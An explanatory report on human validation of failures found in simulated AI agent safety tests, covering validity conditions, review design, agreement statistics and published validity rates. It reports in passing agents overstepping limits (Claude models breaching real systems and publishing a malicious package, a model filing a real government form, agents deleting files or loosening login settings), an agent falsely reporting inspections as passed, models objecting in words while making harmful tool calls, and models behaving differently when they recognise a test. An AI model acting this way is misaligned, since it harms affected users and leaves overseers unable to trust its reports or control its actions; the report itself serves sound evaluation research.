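# Human validation of failures found in simulated agent tests

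## What it means for a simulated failure to be valid

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, a command line or a payment service. Researchers often test agents in simulation, imitating the tools, the user or the whole environment, and look for runs in which the agent did something harmful. Because the runs are simulated, researchers also ask people to review some of the failures and judge whether the same thing could have happened outside the test. Readers often take the share of failures that reviewers confirm as a sign that the test is sound, but how good a sign it is depends on what reviewers must establish before calling a simulated failure real.

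In a hypothetical test run, a tenant asks an agent to pay this month's rent to the landlord, Daniel Miller. The agent searches for "Miller" with a payment tool and gets back two payees, D. Miller and Dana Miller, with no further detail. It sends 1,450 dollars to Dana Miller, receives a confirmation number and tells the tenant that the rent has been sent. No real bank is involved, because a second language model makes up the payees, the confirmation number and the new balance from a description of the payment tool. A third model reads the record and marks the run unsafe.

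*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) identifies wrong inputs to a tool, such as the wrong account for a transfer, as the most common way tool use goes wrong. A simulated run in which an agent sends money to the wrong account is therefore plausible, but that does not show whether a real agent at a bank would have had the chance to make this mistake.

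### Why testers simulate

The most obvious reason to simulate tools is that it saves time. Li and colleagues describe ToolEmu, the 2024 test that pioneered using a language model in place of real tools. They report that GPT-4 simulated 311 tools in 144 test cases, and that testing took about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours in a real sandbox (a sealed-off copy of working software).

Tests that touch live systems can also do damage. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found that, across six of them, its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model published a malicious software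 package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic later attributed the incidents partly to the models, which tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet. In October the company removed live internet access from all its internal evaluations. The cases behind that decision include one in which a model submitted a real government form after losing its practice copy, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

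Some experiments would harm bystanders if run on real systems, however well the agent behaved. *SafeSearch* (2025), which tests agents that search the web, uses simulation because tampering with a real search engine's rankings could harm its other users. Other situations are too rare to wait for. An agent might make thousands of correct payments before it encounters two payees with nearly the same name, but a tester can write that scenario in a minute and run it a hundred times.

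### From scenario to flagged failure

A simulated test starts from a written scenario that gives the agent's role, its task, the state of its environment, its tools and a description, hidden from the agent, of what would count as failure. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used 1,072 scenarios, most of which GPT-5.4 wrote from examples by human experts. In one, the agent is an assistant in a building-permit office and has to review the closing summary for a permit. The summary lists every inspection as passed, but the underlying records show that the fire-safety inspection still has to be repeated and that no supervisor has confirmed the closure.

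When the agent calls a tool, a tool simulator responds in place of the real tool. The simulator may be a language model that makes up responses from the tool's description, as in ToolEmu and the rent run, or a program with made-up records, as in Jia and colleagues' tests. If the scenario includes a person, a simulated user, usually another language model, writes that person's messages.

Jia and colleagues have their simulated user put pressure on the agent. In the permit run, the user mentioned an approaching occupancy deadline, and the agent opened the source records, which clearly showed that an inspection was missing. The user asked the agent not to turn the job into a full re-review, and the agent wrote a note saying it had found no blocking discrepancy. When the user then asked for the status update, the agent moved the permit to final closeout and asserted that all inspections had passed.

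A trajectory is the full record of a run, including every message, tool call and response. An automatic judge, also a language model, reads the trajectory alongside the scenario's definition of failure and labels the run safe or unsafe. Rules can do some of this labelling. For example, Jia and colleagues' tool program records each call to a tool that the scenario forbids, and in the permit run the rule and the judge gave the same result. A flagged failure is a trajectory that the judge or a rule has labelled a failure, whether or not a person has looked at it.

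### Four conditions for a valid failure

A flagged failure is valid if it could really happen. For the rent run, this means that the tenant's situation could arise, that a real bank's tool could give the same answers as the simulated payment tool, that the agent's own action caused the loss, and that the judge read the trajectory correctly. A run that doesn't meet one of these conditions can still look like a failure.

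Suppose the tester had written an address book in which every entry, including the tenant's dentist, is labelled "landlord". An agent that pays the dentist has made a mistake of a kind, but nobody keeps such an address book, so the run is no evidence about rent payments. Testers can choose how realistic a situation must be. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), which studies command-line agents in unfamiliar conditions, has a judge score the realism of each condition from 1 to 5. A 5 requires a close match to a documented, observed or widely recognised failure in real systems. The same rubric separately scores how faithfully the test reproduces the condition, which is sensible because a tester can reproduce a far-fetched situation flawlessly or a common one badly.

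The rent run may well be a common situation simulated badly. A real payment tool might have shown the date of the last payment beside each name. If so, the simulator left out the detail that would have prevented the agent's mistake, and the simulator is at fault. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) lists similar faults in its own sandbox. When an agent used a query syntax that the sandbox did not recognise, the sandbox returned an empty result instead of an error, so the agent could reasonably conclude that nobody matched. When an agent misspelled a field name, the sandbox ignored the filter and returned the whole database. Every query about a portfolio produced the same plausible figures. The researchers invalidated six pilot runs and discarded another forty-five. Simulators can also be too strict. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated tools with recorded calls to a real workplace app,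 and in it a baseline simulator rejected valid requests because of restrictions it had invented.

Another fault in the *Intent Drift* sandbox worked in the agent's favour. When an agent widened its search, the sandbox always returned the fifty most compliant records, so the agent could not reach the people it was supposed to leave alone, whatever it intended. The researchers found this only when they looked for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent. A review of flagged failures would not have found it, because the fault kept failures from appearing.

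Checking simulated responses run by run also misses distortions in how often events occur. *Memphis* (2026) describes a simulated city built from one agent's real attempt at a task that involved human workers. Conditions were harsher in the simulation, where nearly every long ride arrived late and workers who asked for an item were more often turned down the first time. Because a late ride is possible in reality, a failure that follows from one can be valid even though the simulation produces too many such failures.

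The simulated user can also cause harm. If the agent in the rent run had asked which Miller was the landlord and the simulated user had answered "Dana", the agent would have paid the wrong person on its client's instructions. In *RealCLI*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) guard against this by giving the simulated user a script and having a judge audit the user separately from the agent. If the simulated user approves a step the script doesn't cover, and the agent makes an error by following that approval, they count it as the simulator's fault. In 98.0% of the runs they audited, no departure from the script by the simulated user had harmed the evaluation. That figure is reassuring for scripted users, but it cannot carry over to a simulated user that improvises, because there is no script to audit it against.

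Blame is harder to assign when the simulated user's role is to pressure the agent. In another of Jia and colleagues' runs, a user asks for a list of old files that might be worth deleting. On the next turn, the user tells the agent to remove the largest batch at once, without waiting for item-by-item confirmation. The agent does so, and the judge labels the run unsafe because the scenario forbids deletion without explicit confirmation. Reviewers could disagree about whether this was a reckless deletion or obedience to a direct order. The answer depends largely on whether the user giving the order is the workspace owner, for whose review the agent was preparing its recommendations.

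In *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) consider a bare failure label too coarse for cases like this. They list nine possible causes of failure, including the agent, the simulated world, the evaluator and the simulated human, and let a reviewer name a main cause and contributing ones. For example, a travel agent that tries to exceed its budget has failed if the test represented the budget correctly. But if the agent breaks a rule about accessible travel that the scenario's writer left out, the fault lies in the simulated world. The researchers designed their cases but did not run them, so they have not yet shown that reviewers would apply the scheme consistently.

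The last condition is that the judge is right. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors in verified records of agents working with patient files and asked six judge models to find them. When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they wrongly flagged 56% of the correct trajectories. Any of those flags would be an invalid failure even if the situation was plausible and the simulated responses were faithful, because the agent did its job. The judges became much better at telling good runs from bad when they saw the full trajectory and the records system's actual responses. Sometimes, though, there is no clear correct label. When pairs of people labelled 160 of Jia and colleagues' trajectories, they disagreed on one in five.

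Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, treats a test as a chain of task generation, simulation and judgment, and argues that losses of validity at each stage compound. A test that loses 30% of its validity in the first stage, 20% in the second and 25% in the third would keep about 42%, while looking at judgment alone would suggest 75%. Caban presents this as a heuristic, and it assumes that the losses are independent, which they may not be. In Jia and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 expanded the scenarios, helped build the tools, played the user and served as main judge, although three other models judged the runs again. In *Memphis*, a single model simulated the city, graded the attempts and was the main agent. If one model filled all those roles, its mistakes about how banks work would go unnoticed at every stage.

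A flagged failure is confirmed when reviewers accept that it could really happen, but a confirmed failure may not be valid. A reviewer can see from the rent trajectory that the agent paid Dana Miller, but has to know banking software to judge whether a bank's tool would have returned two bare names. Caban makes the general point that raters who agree about a distorted simulation have agreed about the distortion. The four conditions also do not cover a further assumption. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out that simulated audits depend on the model behaving as it would in real use, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

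### Failure rate, validity rate, recall and deployment rate

Reports of simulated tests tend to conflate four quantities. The first is the failure rate in the test, which is the share of runs that the judge or a rule flagged. This is usually the headline figure and is often called the "attack success rate". It averaged 47.1% across twelve agents in Jia and colleagues' tests. The rate depends heavily on the scenarios, which testers write to provoke failures.

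The validity rate, which statisticians call precision, is the share of flagged failures that reviewers confirm among those they review. The best-known example is ToolEmu's rate, which Li and colleagues report as 68.8%. They call the remaining 31.2% a false positive rate, which is a common mistake. A false positive rate is the share of truly safe runs that a test wrongly flags, and it can't be calculated from the flagged runs alone.

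Recall is the share of true failures that the test flags. A test can have a high validity rate and poor recall if, for instance, its judge flags only the most blatant cases. In *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), the automatic judge sometimes rated a run safe even though a rule had detected a leaked document. In the clinical study, the test's original grader accepted all 38 trajectories from which the researchers had removed a required laboratory check. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on agents that handle transactions for real customers, argues that reports of an agent's quality should correct for the failures a judge is known to miss, rather than just mention them.

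Recall is also easy to overstate. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults that left the agent's final reply unchanged and showed a judge only the request and that reply. The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, but it had no evidence of the faults and flagged the fault-free originals exactly as often. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged all of those faults and none of 100 clean runs.

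The deployment rate is how often a failure happens per session or per message in real use. It depends on exposure, which is how often the situation in the scenario arises, and the test fixes this in advance. Every run of the rent test presents the agent with two Millers, but most tenants have one landlord and no other contact with the landlord's name. *SafeSearch* describes its failure rate as a measure of susceptibility under controlled simulation, not of how common failures are in the world. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) cautions against presenting an attack success rate as a naturally occurring rate of harm.

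A deployment rate also applies only to the kind of use in which it was measured. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares forecasts for GPT-5-series models with rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations after release. Most of its experiments leave out business accounts, conversations with attached files and all traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The rates therefore hold mainly for ordinary chat, where an agent seldom handles tasks such as paying someone's rent.

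## How people check simulated failures

Two teams could review the same flagged failures and report quite different validity rates, depending largely on choices they make before anyone reads a trajectory, such as which runs to include and what to ask. Jia and colleagues document most of these choices for the tests that include the permit-office run. In one of their two checks, two annotators each rated 160 scenarios that GPT-5.4 had written. In the other, four annotators working in two pairs labelled 160 trajectories safe or unsafe, with the members of each pair labelling the same runs separately.

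### Drawing the sample

Testers who want a validity rate and nothing else can review only the flagged runs. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) did this in *Counsel* with agents that handle customer service and data analysis. Their reviewers took 20 to 30 minutes per trajectory just to assess errors that a judge had already marked, and in unflagged runs they would have had to find errors from scratch. Reviewing a random sample of flagged runs gives a fair estimate of the validity rate but no information about recall, because reviewers never see the failures that the judge missed.

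Some people still calculate recall from such a sample, which leads to an error that medical researchers call verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if doctors give the definitive test only to patients whose first test was positive, they will overestimate the first test's sensitivity (its recall), because they never count the patients it missed. They will also underestimate how often it correctly clears healthy patients. Checking the negatives less rigorously doesn't remove the bias. In one study of lung scans, 131 patients had normal or near-normal results, but only 57 of them got the definitive test, and the researchers relied on a different standard for the other 74. The equivalent for agents would be to read flagged runs closely and skim the unflagged ones.

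Jia and colleagues chose their 160 trajectories to cover all 16 of their risk categories. Half came from agents whose instructions said they were trusted to work independently, and half from agents warned to stay within normal operations. They do not give the mix of models, which matters because the failure rate ranged from under 10% for some agents to over 80% for another. They also do not report how many of the 160 runs the judge had flagged, so readers cannot calculate a validity rate from their results.

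The scenario check used the first ten model-written scenarios from each category, in the order they came out of an automatic quality filter. If that order reflected quality scores, the reviewers saw scenarios that were better than the test's average.

A random sample may also contain few hard cases, while a sample full of them would make the judge look worse than it is. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, therefore reports results for 158 representative outputs and 40 borderline ones separately. Separating them makes the estimates less precise. The 95% interval for the reviewers' agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ran from 0.57 to 0.91 for the borderline cases and from 0.69 to 0.87 for the representative ones.

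### What reviewers see

Reviewers can miss failures when they see only part of a run. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models unethical workplace requests, such as setting a hiring filter to show only men. In 8.57% of the cases where a model made a substantive tool call, it refused or objected in its reply but still made a harmful call. Someone reading only the replies could easily have passed those runs.

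Jia and colleagues gave their reviewers the task description, the complete trajectory, the tool outputs, the risk category and a short statement of the safety boundary. Reviewers need the boundary because a record of an agent closing a permit doesn't show who has the authority to close it. Including the risk category is more doubtful, because a reviewer who knows that a run tests vulnerability to misleading context knows what kind of mistake to look for, and may find it where a reviewer who wasn't told the category would not.

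Reviewers can also see more than the agent or the judge did. Pisupati and colleagues let reviewers read the steps after a flagged one, which the judge could not see. This helps a reviewer tell whether an odd step was an error. It can also cause hindsight bias, because a reasonable step looks worse to someone who knows the run ended badly.

### Hiding the automatic label

Reviewers who know the judge's verdict tend to adopt it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect with 410 annotators, who tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes from a fixed list. When annotators couldn't see GPT-4's suggestions, 40% of the tags it suggested were also chosen by a majority of the annotators on the excerpt. When they could see the suggestions, the figure was between 81% and 87%. This made GPT-4 look more accurate. Its F1 score, which combines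 precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Seeing the suggestions didn't make the annotators faster.

Tagging themes is more subjective than checking whether money went to the wrong account, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that specialists might resist suggestions better than the crowdworkers they hired. But judging whether a scenario is realistic is also subjective, so the risk that suggestions will sway reviewers seems serious for at least that part of a review.

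Jia and colleagues hid the judge's label and used it only afterwards, to calculate agreement. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* hides the judge's label as well as the model's identity, the reference answers and the other expert's judgments. Medicine has long used the same precaution. QUADAS-2, a checklist for assessing studies of medical tests, includes a question about whether researchers interpreted the reference result without knowing the result of the test under study (reproduced in *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2*).

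Labels can leak in other ways. In the permit run, the tool program's response included a field recording that the agent had called a forbidden tool. Jia and colleagues' reviewers saw tool outputs, and it is unclear from the description of the review whether anyone had removed such fields first. A more basic leak occurs when reviewers know that the sample contains only flagged runs, because they then know the judge's verdict on every run. Mixing in runs that the judge passed solves the problem but gives reviewers more to read.

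Pisupati and colleagues had good reason to show reviewers the judge's output, since the reviewers were grading its written criticisms. The three reviewers agreed well on the same 15 trajectories (Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78), but some of that agreement may come from all three seeing the same criticism. In the tagging experiment, the share of suggested tags that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance.

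### Adding a control

Reviewers who don't know the judge's verdict may still be too ready to call things unsafe. Including control cases that ought to pass reveals this. In *REDPHYS*, Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026) tested models that answer questions about images of physical scenes, such as what a car or a robot arm should do next. Each scene had a correct answer and a "target", a plausible wrong answer that an attacker would try to get the model to give. To find out whether the wrong answers affected safety, they asked annotators whether each answer in all 174 driving and manipulation cases would be unsafe if executed. The annotators saw the answers in random order and did not know which were correct.

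Annotators judged 50.6% of the targets unsafe (about 88 cases), compared with 5.7% of the correct answers (about 10). The low rate for correct answers rules out the possibility that nervous annotators would have called half of any set of driving manoeuvres dangerous. It also makes it more credible that many wrong answers would do no harm. The share of unsafe targets was 73.8% in driving but only 36.7% in manipulation, so a successful attack on a robot arm more often led to a harmless mistake than a dangerous one.

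In the control, annotators judged answers that the researchers had prepared, not an agent's behaviour over several steps. The 5.7% is not a pure error rate, because a correct description of a scene may itself describe something dangerous. Lou and colleagues do not report how many annotators took part or how often they agreed.

For the rent run, a control would be a second run of the same scenario in which the agent asks which Miller is the landlord before it pays. If reviewers marked many such runs as failures, their verdict on the first run would be weak evidence. A stricter control uses near misses. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes software that looks for physically impossible contacts in robot simulators. On one task, people judged 37 of 40 detected events implausible and none of 20 "hard negatives", which look like glitches but should pass. Reviewers who can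 tell the two apart probably aren't just rejecting anything that looks strange.

### Three questions that sound alike

Researchers ask reviewers different questions and often describe all of the answers as human validation.

| Question | What a "yes" establishes | Can a reviewer answer from the transcript alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Is this unsafe? | The agent crossed a stated boundary | Usually, if the transcript comes with the boundary and the tool calls |
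| Is this realistic? | The situation looks plausible to the reviewer | In part: contradictions show, plausible inventions do not |
| Would this happen with the real tool? | The real tool would have given these responses and carried out these actions | No |

In their trajectory check, Jia and colleagues asked whether the agent had respected the stated authority and safety boundaries throughout the run. A reviewer can answer this from the permit run alone, so an "unsafe" label confirms that the judge interpreted the run correctly, but not that the permit office's software would have let an assistant close the file.

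How well reviewers agree depends on what they are judging. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), people scored runs from 0 to 3 on two scales. Their scores matched exactly 91.5% of the time for the risk of the agent's tool calls, but only 49.6% of the time for how likely the run was to complete its task. Jia and colleagues found a smaller gap on their 160 runs. Pairs of reviewers agreed on safety in 80.0% of runs, on whether the agent had refused too much in 83.1%, and on how far it had got with the task in 75.6%.

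Reviewers judge realism by their own sense of how things usually go. The two scenario reviewers gave Jia and colleagues' scenarios an average of 4.31 out of 5 for realism, meaning that the role, task, pressure and consequences were plausible and coherent, but they had no real permit office to compare them with. The more detailed rubric in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) lowers the score when tool results contain suspiciously convenient information or have a format that real systems wouldn't produce. Under this rubric, an unrealistic scenario doesn't necessarily invalidate worrying behaviour, though it makes it harder to tell what the model would do in real use.

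People can be poor at telling simulated conversations from real ones. In *PersonaForge* (2026), annotators judging whether a transcript came from a real user or an AI were right 51.6% of the time, which is close to chance. They judged 72% of the best simulated sessions to be human, and only 75% of the real ones. The result reflects well on the simulator, but it also means that a reviewer's impression that a conversation looks real is weak evidence that it is.

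Reviewers can't tell from the transcript how the real tool would behave, because the transcript contains only what the simulator produced. For the rent run, a reviewer would need the bank's documentation, a test account or a recorded response. Researchers have found partial substitutes. In *RealGUINoise* (2026), which tests agents on screens with realistic disturbances, reviewers carry out each task themselves before they look at the agent's attempt. This shows whether a person can do the task under those conditions.

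Bonás and colleagues replayed the models' stored tool calls in a simulated organisation with made-up employees, files and records, then looked at what had changed. For example, a transcript can show an agent calling a filter on job candidates with empty criteria, but not whether the call would have done anything. The replay shows what the call does in the simulated organisation, but a real company's hiring system might behave differently. Jia and colleagues suggest moving selected scenarios to staging copies of real applications, with the actual tools connected.

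### Who the reviewers are

The expertise a reviewer needs depends on the question they are asked. Jia and colleagues hired undergraduate and graduate students with backgrounds in artificial intelligence, gave them written guidelines with examples and paid them $35 an hour. Students can check a run against a written boundary, but they are less likely to know how a city closes a building permit or what a hospital's triage software allows, both of which appear in the scenarios. The phone study used two product-operations professionals from the internet industry who knew mobile apps, which is closer to the expertise needed to judge realism.

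Another concern is that the people checking failures may be close to the project. People who built a test know what it should catch and may recognise a failure sooner than an outsider would, but they may also see one where an outsider would not. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that plan long computer tasks, relied on two internal annotators. In *Lumen-bench*, one author labelled all 83 cases in the human check without knowing which model had produced each, and agreed with the judge on 89.16% of them. All 83 cases were in Portuguese, so the check provides little evidence of how accurate the judge is on the test's Hindi or Chinese runs.

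The time reviewers have matters as much as their expertise. Jia and colleagues' annotators each worked for two hours. That gave the scenario reviewers 45 seconds per scenario to make three ratings. If the two pairs split the trajectories evenly, each trajectory got about a minute and a half. That pace is not unreasonable for trajectories of at most four turns, but reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), who looked for invented facts in the work of industrial agents, took 8 to 12 minutes per trajectory. Quick reviewers may well catch a forbidden tool call but miss an odd detail in a simulated tool's output.

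### Combining the answers

When reviewers disagree about a run, some researchers leave it out. *LPS-Bench* had two people label 216 runs, and they agreed on 210. The automatic judge matched their label on 202 of those, or 96.19%. Leaving out the other six made little difference, since the figure would still be 93.5% if the judge had been wrong on all six.

In Jia and colleagues' study, two people labeled each of 160 runs and disagreed on 32. The judge matched the human label on 109 of the 128 runs where the pair agreed (85.2%), but it matched only 250 of the 320 individual labels (78.1%). The second figure is lower because the judge always matches exactly one of two opposite labels, so it matched 32 of the 64 labels on the disputed runs. If a third person had settled the disputes, the judge's score on all 160 runs could have been anywhere between 68% and 88%.

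Even the 85.2% match rate doesn't determine the validity rate, the share of flagged failures that are real, because the 19 mismatches could be false alarms, missed failures or both. Suppose the judge had flagged 64 of the 128 agreed runs. The validity rate would be 70% (45 of 64) if all 19 mismatches were false alarms, and 100% if all were missed failures.

Adding another reviewer avoids discarding runs, but the final figure can then be misleading about how much the reviewers agreed. *Fig* (2026), which simulates games between several agents, asked two people whether the opponents behaved realistically. After a third person settled the unresolved cases, the reviewers had accepted 29 of 30 episodes (96.7%) with the newer opponents and 13 of 30 with the scripted ones. Among episodes that both of the first two reviewers labelled, they agreed on only 64.3% of the newer ones and 48.3% of the scripted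 ones. The third reviewer, who rightly wasn't told the earlier judgements, ruled on 12 of the 30 newer episodes and 17 of the 30 scripted ones. The 96.7% therefore still depends heavily on one person's view of what is realistic.

Researchers should measure agreement between annotators before resolving their disagreements. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether agents recognise risk, gave each item to three annotators and recorded their individual labels separately from the final ones, so readers can see that 165 items had unanimous labels, 67 had a majority and 11 ended in a tie.

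### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two reviewers can agree on a high share of cases just because nearly all the cases are alike, for example when they review 100 flagged runs and nearly every run is a true failure.

| | Reviewer B: failure | Reviewer B: no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: failure | 89 | 5 | 94 |
| Reviewer A: no failure | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

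They agree on 90 runs. But each of them says "failure" 94% of the time, so they would agree often even if they handed out labels at random in those proportions. Both would say "failure" in 0.94 × 0.94 of cases and "no failure" in 0.06 × 0.06, which adds up to 88.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the reviewers covered:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

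Kappa here is (0.900 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If the same two people had agreed on 45 failures and 45 safe runs and disagreed on ten, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

The low value reflects real disagreement between the reviewers. Each would report a validity rate of 94%, but of the six runs each rejected, only one was the same. A team that confirmed a failure only when both reviewers accepted it would report 89%, and a team that required only one reviewer to accept it would report 99%.

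Kappa can also mislead in the other direction, since a low value may only mean that there were too few safe runs to show whether the reviewers can recognise one. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe a real case where two vets judged whether 60 dogs were fit for breeding, based on their left eyes. The vets agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the 53 agreements split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa rose to 0.77. They recommend reporting agreement on each answer separately, as well as kappa. In the original data, the vets agreed 94% on "yes" and 22% on "no". The same calculation for the 100 flagged runs gives 95% for "failure" and 17% for "no failure".

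Jia and colleagues report only raw agreement. In their scenario check, a judgment counted as a pass if all three ratings were at least 3 out of 5. Of the two reviewers' 320 judgments, 307 were passes, and the reviewers agreed on 147 of 160 scenarios, or 91.9%. There were 13 failing judgments and 13 disagreements, so the reviewers never rejected the same scenario. Kappa is therefore zero at best, and about −0.04 if the two rejected similar numbers of scenarios. Most of the scenarios are probably good, but the 91.9% is no evidence that the reviewers could tell a bad scenario from a good one.

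For the trajectories, 80% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.60 if each reviewer called half of the runs unsafe, but only about 0.38 if each called four in five unsafe. Readers therefore need to know what share of runs each reviewer called unsafe to work out kappa.

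## What validity rates have been reported

A validity rate is the share of a test's failures that human reviewers decide could really happen. Researchers have published many percentages from human reviews of agent tests, a good number of them above 90%, but most are not validity rates. In many studies, reviewers decided only whether the automatic judge had assessed a run correctly, or whether the run looked realistic.

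### ToolEmu's 68.8%

The figures for ToolEmu, the test in which GPT-4 simulated the tools' responses, come from the survey of agent safety benchmarks by Li and colleagues, not from the ToolEmu paper.

People who reviewed failures identified by ToolEmu judged 68.8% of them to be real-world risks. According to the survey, the 144 test cases covered 36 toolkits (bundles of related tools) and nine categories of risk. The safest agent failed 23.9% of the time.

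The survey's entry on ToolEmu doesn't specify whether reviewers judging "real-world risk" had to establish that the situation might arise, that a real tool might have responded as GPT-4 did, or both. It also doesn't give the number of failures they reviewed, so the precision of the 68.8% rate is unknown. If reviewers confirmed 11 of 16 failures, the 95% interval would run from about 44% to 86%. If they confirmed 110 of 160, it would run from about 61% to 75%.

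Of the 40 behavioural benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued, ToolEmu is the only one in which a language model imitates the tools, while 34 run agents in a sandbox. Programmed tools can also return unrealistic responses, but they don't generate new ones on every run. The share of failures that human reviewers judge valid could therefore be quite different in tests with programmed tools.

### Harms from harmless instructions

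*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains a later validity rate, documented much more fully. The researchers looked for harms that arise from ordinary users' ordinary requests. Their system, AutoElicit, starts from harmless tasks in OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks. A language model rewords the instruction slightly to make a particular harm more likely, and the agent then carries it out on a test computer with real programs, such as a terminal and LibreOffice. If the automatic judge finds no harm, the model rewords the instruction again, up to ten times. Other models reject any wording that sounds unnatural or directly requests the harm.

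In one example, a user wants a restricted account for remote login, and the agent switches on password login for the whole machine. A tool simulator could not have caused this failure, because the agent was changing the settings of real software.

Three researchers reviewed 166 runs that the judge had flagged. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 69 of them, one for each task that had produced a harm, and their severity matched that of Haiku's full set of failures. The other 97 were all the flagged runs from the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 on the instructions that had caused Haiku's worst failures. The reviewers answered four questions about each run in a fixed order and stopped at the first "no".

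| Question | Runs on which all three reviewers agreed | Rejected runs in which at least one reviewer answered "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Did the harm that the judge described take place? | 94.6% | 11 of 34 |
| Was the behaviour truly harmful, given the task? | 81.2% | 19 of 34 |
| Was the instruction harmless and realistic, without pushing the agent into the harm? | 85.1% | 12 of 34 |
| Did the agent's written reasoning show that it intended the step? | 99.0% | 4 of 34 |

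By majority vote, the reviewers confirmed 132 of the 166 runs, or 79.5%. The rate was 76.8% for Haiku and 81.4% for Opus. Most disagreements with the judge were about what counts as harm. Reviewers seldom found that the judge had invented an event, but often found that a flagged action had been a reasonable way to do the task.

The majority vote hides a lot of disagreement. All three reviewers agreed on only 117 of the 166 runs, and Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for three or more reviewers, was 0.453. Together with the majority result, these figures imply that all three reviewers accepted 100 runs, two accepted 32, one accepted 17 and none accepted the remaining 17. A team that required unanimity would have reported a validity rate of 60%, and a team that required only one vote would have reported 90%.

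The rate also depends on how severe the failures are. Reviewers confirmed 39 of the 44 runs that the judge had rated high or critical (89%), but only 29 of the 42 rated low or minimal (69%). Jones and colleagues conclude that their judge is most reliable on the worst harms. The difference also means that their overall rate depends partly on how they chose the runs, since more than half came from instructions selected for severity.

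Because of the fourth question, some failures that could really happen don't count as valid. If an agent means to save a file but clicks "Delete", the study calls this a general mistake, and the reviewers had to reject the run. The study excluded such mistakes because more capable models will probably make fewer of them, but a real user would still lose the file. Counting all four runs that failed this question as valid would have raised the rate only to 81.9%.

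A bigger worry is that the reviewers could see the judge's score, explanation and list of harmful actions in their annotation tool. In the tagging experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, people who could see a model's suggestions made the same choices as the model far more often than people who couldn't. Blind reviewers might well have confirmed fewer than 79.5%.

Jones and colleagues call their figure a "true positive rate", a standard name for recall, but they measured the validity rate, because they began with flagged runs and counted how many were real failures. They also reviewed 50 runs that the judge had passed, one for each task involving several applications, and found one missed harm, an unnecessary change to a code editor's autosave setting. Many teams skip this useful check. The resulting 98% is the share of the reviewed passed runs that were clean, not recall, which also depends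 on how many runs the judge passed in total.

To test whether failures would recur, they repeated 152 of Haiku's successful cases five times each, with the same wording. The agent caused harm in 57.6% of the repeat runs, and 87.5% of the cases produced harm at least once more. An automatic judge scored the repeats, so these figures include its false alarms, but they make it unlikely that most of the failures were flukes.

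### Deciding who was at fault

Another way to check a failure is to ask what caused it. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) did this for agents that carry out finance tasks for a simulated user. Two experts examined 60 failed sessions out of 150 and attributed 53 of the failures (88%) to the agent, 3 to the simulator and 4 to the evaluator.

The sample covered all ten tasks and five systems (four agents and a bare model). The experts didn't know which agent they were looking at. They recorded their own assessment before they saw the automatic grades, but they could see the grades when they assigned blame. Both experts independently found a serious simulator error in the same three sessions. In the most common such error, the simulated user ended the session while the agent was still working.

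The 88% is close to a validity rate because it excludes failures caused by the simulator or the evaluator. It doesn't show that a real client would have made the same request or had the same data. The failures also differ in kind, since an agent in *FINCOSMOS* could fail by doing poor work without putting anyone at risk. Experts may find it easier to agree that a financial report is inadequate than that deleting a folder was reckless.

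### When people check the judge

Many human reviews check the accuracy of the automatic judge rather than whether the failures are valid. The sample normally includes runs that the judge passed, so correctly identifying safe behaviour also raises the judge's score.

*SafeSearch* inserts one unreliable web page, written by a language model, into real search results and tests whether the agent's answer repeats the page's claims. Two of the researchers independently labelled 200 randomly chosen answers, using the same checklist of specific harms as the judge, GPT-4.1-mini. Labelling took one researcher eight hours and the other five, and both reported fatigue. Both researchers and the judge gave the same label to 190 answers (95%).

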